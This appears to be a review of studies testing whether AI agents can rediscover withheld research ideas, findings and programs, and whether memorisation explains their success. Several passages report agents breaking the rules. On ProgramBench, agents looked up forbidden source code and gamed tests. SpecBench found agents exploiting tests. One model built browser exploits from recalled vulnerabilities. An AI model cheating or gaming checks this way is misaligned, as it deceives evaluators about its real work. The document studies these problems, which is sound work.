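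Small differences like those in the first five rows can have several causes, and some have little to do with how easy the method is to reconstruct. These rows alone therefore don't show that there is little point in withholding a methods section.

A score may have no room to rise, as with the closed molecule tool, or the scale may start so low that the method's own contribution looks small. Ellington and colleagues measure from a trivial prediction. Suppose a standard textbook method would already score 0.80 on that scale, so that the new method adds only the last 0.20. An agent that scores 0.82 without the text has recovered a tenth of that addition, and one that scores 0.88 with the paper has recovered 40% of it. The agent would recover four times as much with the text, even though its score would rise by only 0.06. The speedrun does start from a strong score, the previous record, and there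 the right description made a clear difference.

Data can also account for most of a model's performance. Ellington and colleagues show this directly, since scores in their study collapsed only when they removed the training examples. The data probably also explain Holtdirk and colleagues' result. Muthupandiyan and colleagues supplied training data in both conditions, so their test can't show how much the agents relied on the abstract and how much on the data. They suggest exploring controls on data to reduce misuse. Data are less likely to explain the speedrun results, because the data stay the same from record to record and reveal little about the next improvement.

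In all three of these 2026 studies, agents were free to use a method other than the withheld one. An agent that ignores the methods section and writes its own standard program will score the same with or without it. The results therefore concern functional match, and none of them shows that an agent worked out a withheld idea. Zhao and colleagues also compared the agents' code with the human solution. With fuller hints, programs closer to the human one tended to recover more of the speed-up, which suggests the agents gained at least partly by using the intended idea.

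Small samples are the main worry for the tests on biological tools and on the nine prediction tasks. The biological tools test included only three tools, and two of them gave no useful information about the text. The prediction test could easily have missed a modest benefit from the full paper. Holtdirk and colleagues' study, with 169 usable papers, is much less open to this objection.

Models could fill in the withheld text from prior knowledge. This is the greatest concern for ProteinMPNN, because its paper and code have been public since 2022 and Muthupandiyan and colleagues found moderate evidence of memorisation. Ellington and colleagues can't rule out memorisation either. For the social-science studies, Claude reported knowing 14 of the 180 papers but recalled none of their effect sizes to within 0.20, although it might still have remembered something about the methods. Weston and colleagues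 generated their samples for the test, so the models could not have seen the answers.

Agents may also fail to use text that would help a better reader. The speedrun models did worse when they had more to read, and Claude missed most of the published effects with the full methods section available. If current agents are just poor readers, the full paper will become more useful to a copier as they improve, and withholding it will give a tool more protection. But withholding the methods will protect a tool no better from future models than it does now if the data alone are enough to copy it.

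## Can models infer the central idea from the problem or from earlier literature?

In most of the tests so far, an agent could run its program and learn from the result. Here, a model gets only a research problem, or the literature that came before a paper, and has to name the paper's central idea without such feedback. Success means a method match. Models usually suggest something plausible, but in the two main tests a single model's guesses matched the published idea less than a fifth of the time.

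### From a problem statement

*AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) started with the abstracts of 1,214 papers accepted by the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. A language model rewrote each abstract as a problem of two or three sentences, with instructions not to hint at the solution. Another model, the solver, proposed an approach in three to five sentences without searching the web or running code. The solver criticised and revised its own draft, and a reviewing model could send the draft back for more work.

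A model judge then assessed whether the proposal would solve the problem and, separately, how close it was to the published approach. Closeness ran from 0 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a match. Mishra and colleagues repeated the grading with a second judge, so each cell below has two figures:

| Solver | Judged workable | Matched the published idea |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 74%, 84% | 19%, 18% |
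| Qwen-235B | 44%, 67% | 8%, 8% |
| Mistral-24B | 35%, 50% | 6%, 6% |

The share of proposals rated workable depends a lot on the judge. Changing the judge raised Qwen's share by 23 points but barely changed the match rates. The finding that over 70% of proposals were workable is therefore much less reliable than the finding that under 20% matched.

All three solvers are open-weight models, and none was among the strongest available even in 2025. The best one matched more than twice as often as the other two, so a current frontier model would probably do better than 19% on the same problems.

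Mishra and colleagues also asked 20 AI researchers to compare GPT-OSS-120B's proposals with the human solutions, without knowing which was which. The problems came from papers submitted to ICLR in 2026, too late for the model to have seen them in training. Excluding ties, the researchers judged the model's proposal better at solving the problem 73.5% of the time and more original 65.2% of the time. They were about evenly split on feasibility.

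These preferences are weaker evidence than they look. The experts compared short descriptions without building anything. The solver had revised its proposal to answer the problem statement, whereas the human authors had never seen that statement. The experts also agreed with one another only slightly more than chance (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In a smaller tournament that Mishra and colleagues judged themselves, human abstracts won 17 comparisons and lost one.

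### Ideas from another field

When the models missed the published idea, they often proposed something conventional. One problem asked how to make AI agents faster without changing their behaviour, given that each action has to wait for a reply from a remote service. In the published solution, a small, fast model guesses the agent's next actions, and the system starts them in parallel and discards any wrong guesses. The idea comes from computer processors, which start work on an instruction before they know whether they will need it. GPT-OSS-120B suggested storing earlier results and grouping requests, and Mistral-24B suggested compiling the agent to run locally. These changes might save some time, but they don't involve guessing the agent's next actions.

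Another paper's goal was to better estimate when neural networks that analyse graphs might be wrong. Its method used spiking neural networks, which imitate the way nerve cells fire. Both models instead proposed standard methods from probability theory.

Mishra and colleagues conclude that models can find a solution within familiar methods but fail when it has to come from a distant field. This is plausible, but it rests mainly on a few worked examples. They don't report a separate match rate for papers that borrow from another field. The processor trick also wasn't very distant, since researchers already used a version of it to make language models generate text faster.

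*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reports that models' ideas cluster around bridging existing lines of work and synthesising methods, while human papers spread over a wider range. The problem is therefore probably not a failure to combine ideas. Models may combine ideas readily but choose ones that are already closely related. This would resemble how they filled in omitted details, where they were better at supplying the usual choice than an unusual one.

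### From the reference list

Chen and colleagues gave models earlier literature but no problem statement. Their 643 hidden papers were oral presentations from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning and articles from five *Nature* journals, covering astronomy, chemistry, materials, medicine and physics. For each hidden paper, a model received the titles and abstracts of the earlier works that the paper cited. Neutral labels replaced details such as journal names. The model had to work out both what question this reading might have led to and how the researchers answered it.

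Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, each made five guesses per paper. Average match rates ranged from 3.4% to 15.0%, depending on the model and the field. Machine learning, the field closest to the secrets an AI laboratory would want to keep, was the hardest for all seven models. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average match rate there, at 8.2%.

Some matches were very specific. One hidden paper measured how much a language model can memorise. It trained models on random data, which has no pattern to learn, so a model could predict only what it had memorised. It estimated that models store about 3.6 bits per parameter (an adjustable number in the network). Kimi K3, working from the references, proposed training on random data for the same reason and calculating the same quantity.

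But that paper had been public since 2025, and Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so the model may have been trained on it. Memory is unlikely to explain every match, because models also matched some papers that appeared after their knowledge cutoffs.

### Review and a tournament

The match rate rose a great deal when Chen and colleagues combined the four best models:

1. Each model wrote five guesses, numbered one to five, which made 20 in all.
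2. The other models criticised each guess, and the model that wrote it could revise it.
3. The four guesses with the same number met in a tournament. In each contest, the two models that had written neither guess voted for the one that better fitted the reference list.
4. The five winners became the system's answer.

No model saw the hidden paper at any stage. The match rate averaged 36.0% across the six fields, and was 22.9% in machine learning and 41.6% in medicine.

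Some of this gain could come from having 20 guesses to choose from instead of five. Chen and colleagues estimated how much by going back to the models' original, unrevised guesses. These figures pool all 643 papers, so the system's rate is slightly below its average across fields:

| How the five guesses were chosen | Share that matched |
|---|---|
| At random from the four models | 12.6% |
| All from the best single model in each field | 14.6% |
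| Best guess for each number, picked with the answers in view | 30.8% |
| Four-model system | 35.6% |
| Best five of the 20, picked with the answers in view | 44.5% |

Generating extra guesses doesn't help if the system chooses among them at random. If it had always chosen the best original guess that the tournament's rules allowed, it would have scored 30.8%. The real tournament chooses without access to the answers, so selection alone should have produced a lower score. The system scored higher than 30.8%, which suggests that the revisions improved some guesses.

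The scoring may also have favoured the system because its guesses were longer and a somewhat different panel of judges graded them. Chen and colleagues have not yet tested one model with 20 guesses and the same review and tournament, so it isn't clear that the method needs four different models.

The winners may also have been less varied, because the tournament allowed several of them to be versions of the same idea. That would help explain why the system found the idea in hardly any additional papers.

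### Hints that come from the answer

Testers usually write the prompt with the finished paper in front of them, so part of the answer can slip into the prompt. In one problem, Mishra and colleagues asked how associative memory models, which retrieve stored items from partial cues, could capture hierarchies, "given that Euclidean representations distort deep tree-like structures". The published paper moves such a memory into hyperbolic space, a curved geometry in which trees fit with little distortion. GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral-24B both proposed this, and Mishra and colleagues present the result as a clean rediscovery of a non-obvious idea.

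Yet hyperbolic space is a well-known remedy for that distortion. The problem statement includes both the type of model and the fault in ordinary geometry, which leaves little to infer. Asking only how to store hierarchies better would have been a harder test.

A model judge rated the problem statements for leakage on a scale from 1 (no hint) to 10 (the solution spelled out). The average was low, at about 2, but a minority of statements could still leak badly and account for many of the matches. Mishra and colleagues don't report how the match rate varies with leakage.

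Earlier tests revealed more of the answer. In *MOOSE-Chem*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) had chemistry doctoral students divide each of 51 papers from 2024 into a background, one or more "inspirations" and a hypothesis. Yang and colleagues illustrate the scheme with backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks. The background is a network with several layers, the inspiration is the chain rule from calculus, and the hypothesis is that the chain rule can be used to train the network.

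One system receives the background of a paper whose main innovation is withheld, then searches up to 3,000 chemistry papers for inspirations. It combines each inspiration with the background in several ways, criticises and revises the results, and ranks them. It reportedly recovered the main innovation for many of the papers tested.

The division also shows why a hint helps so much. Yang and colleagues treat the chance of reaching the hypothesis as the chance of finding each inspiration multiplied by the chance of combining it correctly with what is already there. If a model found the right inspiration 20% of the time and then combined it correctly 50% of the time, it would reach the hypothesis in 10% of attempts, or in 50% if given the inspiration. For a hypothesis that needs two inspirations, it would succeed in 1% of attempts without help and 25% if given both.

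Even the background can hint at the answer, because the students wrote it after reading the paper, and a well-chosen question may point straight to the hypothesis. Yang and colleagues recognised this and prepared stricter versions of the questions and background surveys. The students also checked that the background and inspirations could logically lead to the hypothesis. This makes the test fair, but it guarantees a short path to the answer, which someone trying to infer a real secret wouldn't have.

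*ResearchBench* (2025) extended the approach to twelve disciplines. Chen and colleagues note that both *ResearchBench* and *MOOSE-Chem* take their background and inspirations from the target paper. A high score on either mostly shows that a model can combine these elements once it has been given them.

Models often miss the central idea even when they are given summaries of the earlier work it builds on. In *GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a model read each target paper and picked the two earlier works whose ideas the paper combined. The models under test received summaries of those two works and had to predict the paper's main insight. A model judge scored how similar each prediction was to the actual insight, from 1 to 10. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged 4.75, which means its predictions typically had roughly the right topic but missed the core contribution. The far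 larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same.

Chen and colleagues' reference lists are a weaker hint, because nobody marked the important entries. This may be one reason why GPT-OSS-120B's 19% in *AInstein* is higher than any of the much stronger models achieved alone with a reference list, although the two tests also used different papers and different standards for a match. The lists still come from the hidden paper, whose authors had already done part of the work of developing their idea by searching a large literature and selecting the relevant works. A rival trying to reconstruct a company's unpublished method has no such list.

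### When the main claim is visible

In a small 2026 experiment, testers gave models the main claim and opening experiment from each of four recent AI safety papers, but withheld the follow-up experiments. Models could submit up to 64 proposals for the missing experiments. A model judge accepted a proposal only if it varied the same thing as a hidden experiment and measured something comparable.

GPT-5.5 had the best results overall. It recovered an average of 6.0 of the 8 hidden claims in one paper, 8.8 of 12 in another and 5.0 of 9 in a third, but only 1.2 of 7 in the fourth. On that paper, seven models together found only two of the claims.

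The fourth paper showed that some models behave badly only when a prompt resembles their harmful training data. The two claims that models recovered were natural next steps, such as changing the proportion of harmful data. The other five concerned inoculation prompting, a separate technique in which developers openly ask for the bad behaviour during training to make it less likely later. No model connected the paper's finding to this technique. After the testers revealed one of the five claims, models found the claim most closely related to it in about a quarter of runs, but never found the two least related.

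The raw counts understate how useful a few proposals from this experiment would have been to a rival, because a good follow-up is worth running whether or not the original authors ran it. A critic objected that some papers could have gone in several justifiable directions, so it is hard to mark a proposal wrong for differing from the paper. The critic also worried that the experiment used too few papers and that the prompts might not have drawn out the models' full ability.

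### Is a low match rate a failure?

In all of these tests, a model may miss the published idea because it can't find it or because many other ideas would have worked equally well. Mishra and colleagues favour the second explanation because models proposed workable ideas much more often than they matched the published one.

One way to judge whether models can infer a paper's central idea is to compare them with how often human researchers match one another's ideas. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the literature of four areas of computing research up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared them with papers that people published in the same areas in 2026. The prompt couldn't give away a particular paper's idea because no particular paper was the target.

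A model judge compared proposals with papers on features such as the problem, the motivation and the approach, giving more weight to rarer kinds of agreement. Zhong and colleagues then scored the human papers against one another in the same way. Only 4% to 7% shared an approach with any of their five closest matches. By that standard, a low match rate is normal, and even an excellent researcher would usually fail to guess what a colleague was about to publish.

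The models did much worse than that, averaging 18% of the human level for matching ideas. Writing more proposals helped only a little, even when there were as many proposals as human papers. Models matched the papers' problems far more often than their approaches. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, covered up to about 3% of the problems but less than 1% of the approaches.

One of the human papers was about "mixture of experts" models, which use only a few parts of a large network, called experts, for each piece of text. Loading experts into memory takes time, so the paper retrained the component that chooses them to favour ones already loaded. In one proposal, Qwen3.8-27B left the network unchanged and suggested predicting which experts would be needed next, so that they could be loaded early. In another, written under different instructions, it proposed the paper's approach. The first proposal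 counts as a miss, although an engineer might reasonably have tried either method.

Zhong and colleagues also checked whether the unmatched proposals, those with no human counterpart, were good ideas that people had overlooked. Eleven reviewers rated 192 proposals and papers without knowing which were which. On a 100-point scale for expected success, unmatched proposals averaged 47, matched proposals 54, and human papers about 71. Many of the unmatched proposals therefore seem to be worse ideas, not just different ones.

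There are reasons to discount some of that gap. Researchers tend to publish ideas that worked, and the proposals had not been filtered this way. Reviewers also identified 86% of the proposals as AI-written, which may have influenced their ratings. Matched and unmatched proposals trailed the human papers by the same 11 points in overall rating.

Most of the six models were small or inexpensive, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but reviewers gave it the lowest ratings, so a model that is good at guessing what people will do isn't necessarily good at research.

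Models also seem able to learn to guess what researchers will do. He-Yueya and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to produce insights closer to those in real papers. On papers published after those in its training data, the trained model's similarity score was about 35% higher than Gemini 3 Pro's, and the improvement extended to fields outside its training examples. General-purpose models may therefore score low partly because nobody has trained them for this task. A company's rival could train such a model on public papers, though it would reflect the kinds of ideas that researchers publish.

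Both explanations of the low match rates seem partly right. Many problems do have several reasonable solutions, but reviewers often judged the models' alternatives to be weaker than the published ones. The experts in *AInstein* were more favourable, perhaps because they compared short answers to a precise question instead of full research plans. Zhong and colleagues cite work by Si and colleagues in which model-written ideas had an early advantage over human ones, but the advantage narrowed once researchers carried the ideas out. How good a proposal looks on paper is thus a poor guide to whether it would replace a withheld method. Neither Mishra and colleagues nor Zhong and colleagues tested the models' proposals experimentally.

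## Can agents rediscover a finding or rebuild a program by running experiments?

The models in *AInstein* could criticise their ideas but couldn't try them out. An agent that can run experiments may find that a guess is wrong and replace it. How much this helps depends on what the agent can compare its results with. An agent copying a program can run the original and the copy on the same input and compare the outputs. An agent trying to rediscover a scientific finding can take measurements but has no answer key to show whether it measured the right thing.

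### Rediscovering a published finding

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents research questions from 30 published papers about how language models behave. For one paper, the agent received the data, the measure of success and the question of how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long prompt. It had to design an experiment, run it and report a conclusion. To match the paper, it had to find that accuracy is highest when the information is near the start or end of the prompt and lowest when it is in the middle.

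The questions came from a model that broke each paper down into a broad question, narrower questions and individual experiments. The testers chose an experiment behind one of the paper's main figures or tables and gave the agent the question one level above it. If they had described the experiment itself, the agent would only have had to program it. The question can still give away part of the answer, as *AInstein*'s problem statements can. For example, an agent that reads the question about position already knows what to vary.

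To score the agent, GPT-5.2 splits its conclusion and the published result into single claims and decides which ones match. Suppose the paper makes four claims and the agent makes five. If three of the agent's claims agree with the paper and together cover two of the paper's four, the agent's precision is 60% and its recall is 50%. Its F1 is then 2 × 60 × 50 / (60 + 50), or about 55 out of 100. When people checked a third of the reference cases, GPT-5.2's decisions agreed with theirs fairly well, with an F1 of 89.

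Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the highest average score, 46.7 with Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI's Codex averaged 41.9 with GPT-5. OpenHands, an open-source agent, averaged 37.9 with GPT-5 and 31.9 with the older o4-mini. Most of these runs date from August 2025, so current models would probably do better.

Each agent tried each task three times, and the averages hide large differences between runs. On a paper about whether models can detect when someone is testing them, Claude Code averaged 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect runs and one zero would give. Someone without the published paper could see that the three runs disagreed but couldn't tell which were correct.

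### Why planning failed more often than code

Wang and colleagues traced each wrong or missing claim to one of four stages: planning the research, writing the code, running the experiment or drawing the conclusion. They used a model to suggest the cause of each error, then checked its suggestions. Most errors came from planning and conclusions.

A likely reason is that a broken program often crashes, which alerts the agent, while a badly designed experiment can run without errors and produce a neat table of numbers.

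One of the papers tested whether a model's medical predictions depend on a patient's race. The original experiment removed every sign of race from a set of clinical notes, added back a single racial label, and compared the model's predictions when only the label differed. All four agents skipped the removal and added labels to notes that still contained other clues about the patient, so their experiments couldn't separate the effect of the label from that of the clues. Two agents scored zero in every run, and none averaged more than 34.2. The best average on the question about position was 91.7, perhaps because that question nearly specifies the experiment to run.

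Agents also seem to have rarely lost points for true findings that the original authors didn't report. Depending on the agent, 76% to 95% of the unmatched claims either contradicted the paper or didn't address the question, and only 5% to 11% were plausible alternatives. A question about how a particular model behaves usually has one answer, unlike an engineering problem, which many different methods may solve. Sorting the claims this way assumes that the paper is right, so an agent that ran a sound experiment and found that the published result didn't hold would still count as contradicting it.

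Coding is still an obstacle when experiments are more demanding. On ten further papers, about image models and the inner workings of neural networks, three agents each averaged below 25. OpenHands with GPT-5 exceeded its one-hour limit on three of the five neural-network tasks. Agents did better when they could generate their own test data, such as simple geometric drawings, than when they had to set up an existing dataset.

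### Groups of agents

A newer study, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026), got much further by having several agents work together for longer. It used Station, a simulated research community with six agents. Three run Gemini 3.1 Pro, two run Claude Opus 4.8 and one runs GPT-5.5. The agents choose their own topics, send experiment instructions to a coding assistant, and exchange messages. They also write papers, which other agents can read and build on once a reviewing agent accepts them. A run lasts 300 rounds without internet access. Another agent then combines the findings into a report of about 8,000 words.

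The questions came from three papers presented at ICLR in 2025 and 2026:

- Does a network that learned to solve a box-pushing puzzle form plans, although nobody programmed it to?
- Do a language model's outputs have a simple mathematical structure that helps to predict or generate text?
- How do recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, keep track of when something happened?

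Du and Chung gave agents the trained models, or the means to train them, but withheld the findings. Before the runs, they divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts. A model judge counted a part as recovered only if the agent's report stated it and gave evidence for it. One of the puzzle paper's authors graded six reports without knowing which system had written them, and agreed with the judge on 64 of 66 decisions.

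For comparison, Du and Chung gave the same questions to a version of Codex in which one agent delegates work to others, and to AI Scientist-v2, an open-source system that searches through a branching tree of experiments. Each system had three runs per question. The ranges for AI Scientist-v2 cover three different models:

| Question | Station | Codex | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in a puzzle-solving network | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
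| Structure in a language model's outputs | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| Memory in recurrent networks | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

These percentages can't be compared with the F1 scores in *FIRE-Bench* because they are closer to recall. A false claim on an unrelated point doesn't lower the percentage, and an 8,000-word report has room for many claims. The questions also give the agent hints. For example, an agent asked how a network's plans guide its behaviour can guess that the network has plans.

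The comparison between systems is more informative because every system had the same question, the same total time for experiments and a long report, but it doesn't show which feature of Station mattered most. Du and Chung tested two additions meant to keep agents from giving up on a hard topic. One is a supervising agent that keeps the others on a chosen topic for at least 60 rounds. The other makes each agent stop every 50 rounds and review its work as an outside human expert would. One agent had been studying how the puzzle network represents walls, which never move. After a review, it switched to the movable boxes, which are much more relevant to planning.

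Removing both additions lowered Station's recovery on the puzzle question from 75.8% to 57.9%, or by about two of the 11 parts. The lower score is still three times the best result from the other systems, so most of Station's lead on this question must come from something else. It could be the mixture of models, the shared papers, or more thinking by more agents. Chung also co-wrote the puzzle paper, on which Station did best. The agents never saw the paper's findings, but Chung's knowledge of what such research needs may have helped in designing the system.

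The agents recovered early findings more often than the later findings that built on them. They usually discovered that they could read the puzzle network's future moves from its internal activity. They had more trouble changing that activity to alter the network's plan, and they missed that the network plans in two directions at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

The published paper on recurrent networks explains how the networks represent and forget information, but agents given this question often drifted towards trying to improve the networks' memory. That is arguably easier because a score shows whether each change has worked. Du and Chung compare this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

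A published finding can be an uncertain standard. In a separate run without a target paper, Station's agents studied how a model trained on another model's number sequences can acquire that model's preference for cats. They found the effect was strongest at an intermediate value of one training setting. Nief and colleagues reported the same pattern in a paper released after the agents' knowledge cutoffs. But Du and Chung also cite a post by Lawrence Feng. According to the post's title, the effect occurs at every value, given the right learning rate and enough data. If Feng is right, the agents and Nief and colleagues may both have found a pattern that depends on how they trained their models.

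### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) has agents try to rebuild a program while checking their work directly against the original. An agent gets a compiled program, which a computer can run but people can't easily read, and its user documentation, and must write new source code that behaves the same way. It can run the original as often as it likes, but it can't inspect the file's contents or go online.

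The 200 programs are open-source tools, including the video converter FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the interpreter for the PHP programming language. They range from 212 to 2.7 million lines of code, with a median of 8,635. Hidden tests, a median of 770 per program, compare the copy's behaviour with the original's. An agent solves a task only if its copy passes every test.

Yang and colleagues tried nine models, and none solved a task. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. The standard is strict, because a copy that passes 99% of 770 tests still fails about eight of them and does not count as solved. Such a copy might be good enough for a user who needs only the common features, unless one of the failures is serious, such as corrupting a file.

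Larger programs were generally harder. Models did better on small tools such as fzf, which searches through lists, than on FFmpeg or PHP, and mostly the same programs were hard for every model. Yang and colleagues don't break success down by exact size, but the 207 runs that passed at least 75% of the tests give some indication. The original programs in those runs had a median of 3,068 lines, about a third of the median for the full set. A larger program has more code to write and more behaviour to discover, and the agent has to think of an input that reveals each behaviour.

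The agents had up to six hours, but in 98.1% of runs they chose to stop before reaching a limit. GPT-5.4 typically issued just 17 commands and wrote nearly all its code in one step. Yang and colleagues conclude that the limits didn't hold the models back. The agents also handed in faulty copies while they could still have compared them with the original, much as *RECLAIM*'s agents left most of their computing budget unused.

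Agents that worked longer did not always produce better copies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically issued 868 commands and cost $27 per program, yet it came close to a full solution less often than Opus 4.7, which cost about $4. Besides persisting, an agent has to choose useful comparisons and write code it can correct without breaking something else.

### Later results and disputed tests

The score of zero lasted less than a week after the paper's date. Lieret (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had solved the first task at two settings for how much it reasons. The model wrote two quite different programs with the same behaviour, one in C and the other in Python.

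Flawed tests may cause some of the failures. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* argues that some tests check behaviour that neither the documentation nor sensible experimenting would reveal, and gives seqtk, a tool for biological sequences, as an example. An agent might never try the one command that triggers such behaviour. Yang and colleagues had anticipated this problem, and their audit of all 200 programs found no tests of undocumented commands or options. If the critic is right about seqtk, the audit missed at least one case, and a perfect score on that program would depend partly on luck or on having seen its code.

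*MirrorCode* (2026), a similar test from the research organisation Epoch AI, dealt with this by choosing programs more carefully. According to Yang and colleagues, its testers hand-picked four programs that a human engineer could rebuild under similar conditions, and whose behaviour and documentation came close to a full specification. According to the title of its preliminary report, there is evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take weeks. This is compatible with the low scores on *ProgramBench*, which can test any consistent behaviour, however obscure.

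Later *ProgramBench* scores listed for Claude Fable 5 may belong to another model. Anthropic's safeguards make Fable 5 refuse some requests or pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and a chart in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives this fallback rate as 100% on *ProgramBench*. The test's instructions describe the work as reverse engineering, which may have triggered the safeguards. If so, a rival who openly asked the model to copy a product might trigger them too.

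Agents also try to cheat. When Yang and colleagues allowed internet access but told agents not to look up the source code, a panel of model judges flagged the three stronger models for cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks. In most of these cases, the agent had found the original code online. Snorkel AI (2026), a company that builds AI tests and training data, notes that the *ProgramBench* team has since reported agents gaming the test even without internet access. Results obtained this way are poor evidence of how well an agent can reconstruct a method whose code isn't available anywhere.

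### What a checkable target changes

Agents scored lower on rebuilding programs than on rediscovering findings, but the programs were judged by a stricter standard. Station recovered most of the findings in two papers, while the first nine models on *ProgramBench* solved no tasks. A finding only had to be substantially the same as the published one, whereas a program had to match the original on hundreds of exact tests. Being able to check a target makes mistakes easier to correct, but the agent still has to get just as many things right.

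The advantage is clearest after a mistake. If an agent's copy of a spreadsheet tool drops the last row of a file, the agent can run the original and the copy on that file, see the missing row, and know where to look for the fault. The agents studying race and medical predictions had no such comparison. Repeating their experiment could have made the result more precise without showing whether it answered the right question.

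An agent that compares its program with the original finds only the mistakes it checks for. A program with 20 on-off options has more than a million combinations of settings, not counting the different files a user might supply. Agents may also write code that passes a check without doing the underlying job. *SpecBench* (2026) found that coding agents exploited tests in this way across different models and program sizes. A careful person using an agent to copy a program would therefore hide some comparisons from the agent, as *ProgramBench* does.

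The same reasoning applies to a withheld method whose outputs are public, though how easily it can be reconstructed depends heavily on the form of those outputs. If a company lets customers submit their own inputs, a customer who is building a copy can test it against each output. Keeping the code secret then protects the product's behaviour mainly because exploring that behaviour takes time. The company can slow this further by charging for each request or limiting the number of requests, but *ProgramBench* does neither. A customer who has the program itself is in a stronger position than the agents were, because nothing physically stops the customer from trying to decompile it.

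Random outputs are harder to learn from than repeatable ones. *ProgramBench* keeps only tests that the original program passes every time, but a molecule-design tool may give different answers to the same request, so the copier has to compare large batches of molecules instead of single answers. A published score or a fixed set of examples is even less useful, because the copier can't run the test that would distinguish between two remaining guesses. For example, the agents that tried to reproduce the Milky Way measurement had one published number and several possible ways of reaching it.

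Matching outputs also doesn't show how the original program works. The better copies in *ProgramBench* had a median of 1,173 lines and 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines and 15 files for the originals. Across all runs, half the copies were in a different programming language from the original.

Outputs reveal even less when the withheld method is a process for making something, such as a recipe for training a language model. Outsiders can query a company's finished model as much as their budget allows, but those queries test only what the recipe produced. To test a guess about the recipe, they have to train a model with it and compare the two models. That may take weeks of computing, compared with a few seconds to test a guess about a small program.

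## Is success memory, and how do agents do on unpublished work?

Most of the tests so far, including the one on ProteinMPNN, hid methods that were already public, so some of the agents' success may be memorisation. A company with an unpublished method needs to know how much, because a model can't have memorised a method that wasn't in its training data.

### How memory can pass for reconstruction

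Models rarely reproduce a whole program word for word. But a published method also appears in tutorials, rewritten code, forum questions and one-sentence summaries in later papers. A model may retain nothing of the original paper and still have learned from these sources that a certain type of network suits protein sequences. That knowledge is hard to distinguish from ordinary expertise, and a human expert would have picked it up in much the same way.

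A test on ProteinMPNN probably overstates how well the same agent would do on a secret tool of the same difficulty, even if the agent remembers none of the code. The agent may have learned from tutorials about ProteinMPNN and from later tools that borrowed from it, and these wouldn't exist if ProteinMPNN had stayed secret. General expertise doesn't bias the test, because it would help with a secret tool too.

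A model can also succeed by recalling a different problem from the one it was given. OpenAI gives an example from ExploitBench, a security test in which a model must build a working attack from a description of a known flaw in part of the Chrome browser and the patch that fixed it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra failed to build an attack on the given flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that. Astra scored 100% on the whole test, even at the lowest reasoning setting tried, and OpenAI thinks memory may have inflated the score.

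OpenAI then assembled a new set of flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still produced working attacks much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Memory may well have raised Astra's earlier score, but Astra didn't need it to produce working attacks.

### What the usual checks miss

Testing only on papers newer than the model's knowledge cutoff is the strongest check for memorization when the dates are right, but cutoff dates are often uncertain. Some developers state only a month, and others give no date. The idea in a paper may also have appeared earlier, in a talk or a student's thesis. The same papers also can't be used to check later models, because they will be in those models' training data.

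Testers can also give a model a paper's title and authors and ask what the paper did. Holtdirk and colleagues ran a similar check on whether Claude knew their social-science papers. A model that fails this check may still remember the method when it sees the abstract or the data's column names. A pass may also have been a good guess, since a title often reveals a good deal. Asking the same question about papers newer than the model's training cutoff would show how often a model can pass by guessing.

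To check whether an agent relied on memory, testers can have a model judge scan the transcript of what the agent wrote and did for details that the agent could not have got from the task, such as an odd setting from the original code. But an agent can use what it remembers without writing it down, and newer models can do more without written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute estimated the length of mathematics problem that a model can solve half the time with no visible working. Its estimates, reported in OpenAI's account of Astra, were 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute added that memory may have inflated Astra's figure.

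Testers can also check for memorization by counting the long stretches of the agent's code that exactly match the original. This misses code that the agent memorized but rewrote, since renaming variables can break a match. It can also flag code that the agent didn't memorize, because many programs load data or save results with nearly identical code.

These checks look for signs of memory. None of them measures how much worse the agent would have done without it.

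### Signs of recall in rebuilt biology tools

Muthupandiyan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for evidence of recall in the transcripts of all 72 of their attempts to rebuild biological AI tools. They told it to ignore standard design choices and anything in the supplied materials. Evidence counted as clear only if it included several accurate, non-obvious details. The model found clear evidence in 7 runs and suggestive evidence in another 17.

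All 7 clear cases came from ProteinMPNN, the oldest of the three tools and the one that other people have copied most. For the two tools with public code, the testers also measured the share of each agent's code that lay in exact matches of at least 25 tokens (a token is a word, symbol or similar unit of code). These are the results for ProteinMPNN:

| Agent | Runs with clear signs, of 6 | Runs with suggestive signs, of 6 | Matching code, abstract only | Matching code, full paper |
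|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3 | 2 | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 1 | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 0 | 5 | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 2 | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Neither check found any sign of recall in GPT-5.6 Sol's three runs with only the abstract, yet its tools averaged 82% of the original's score. Qwen3.8 had signs of recall in five of its six runs but produced the weakest tools. So an agent could apparently build a fairly good copy without remembering the original's code, and remembering some of it did not ensure a better one.

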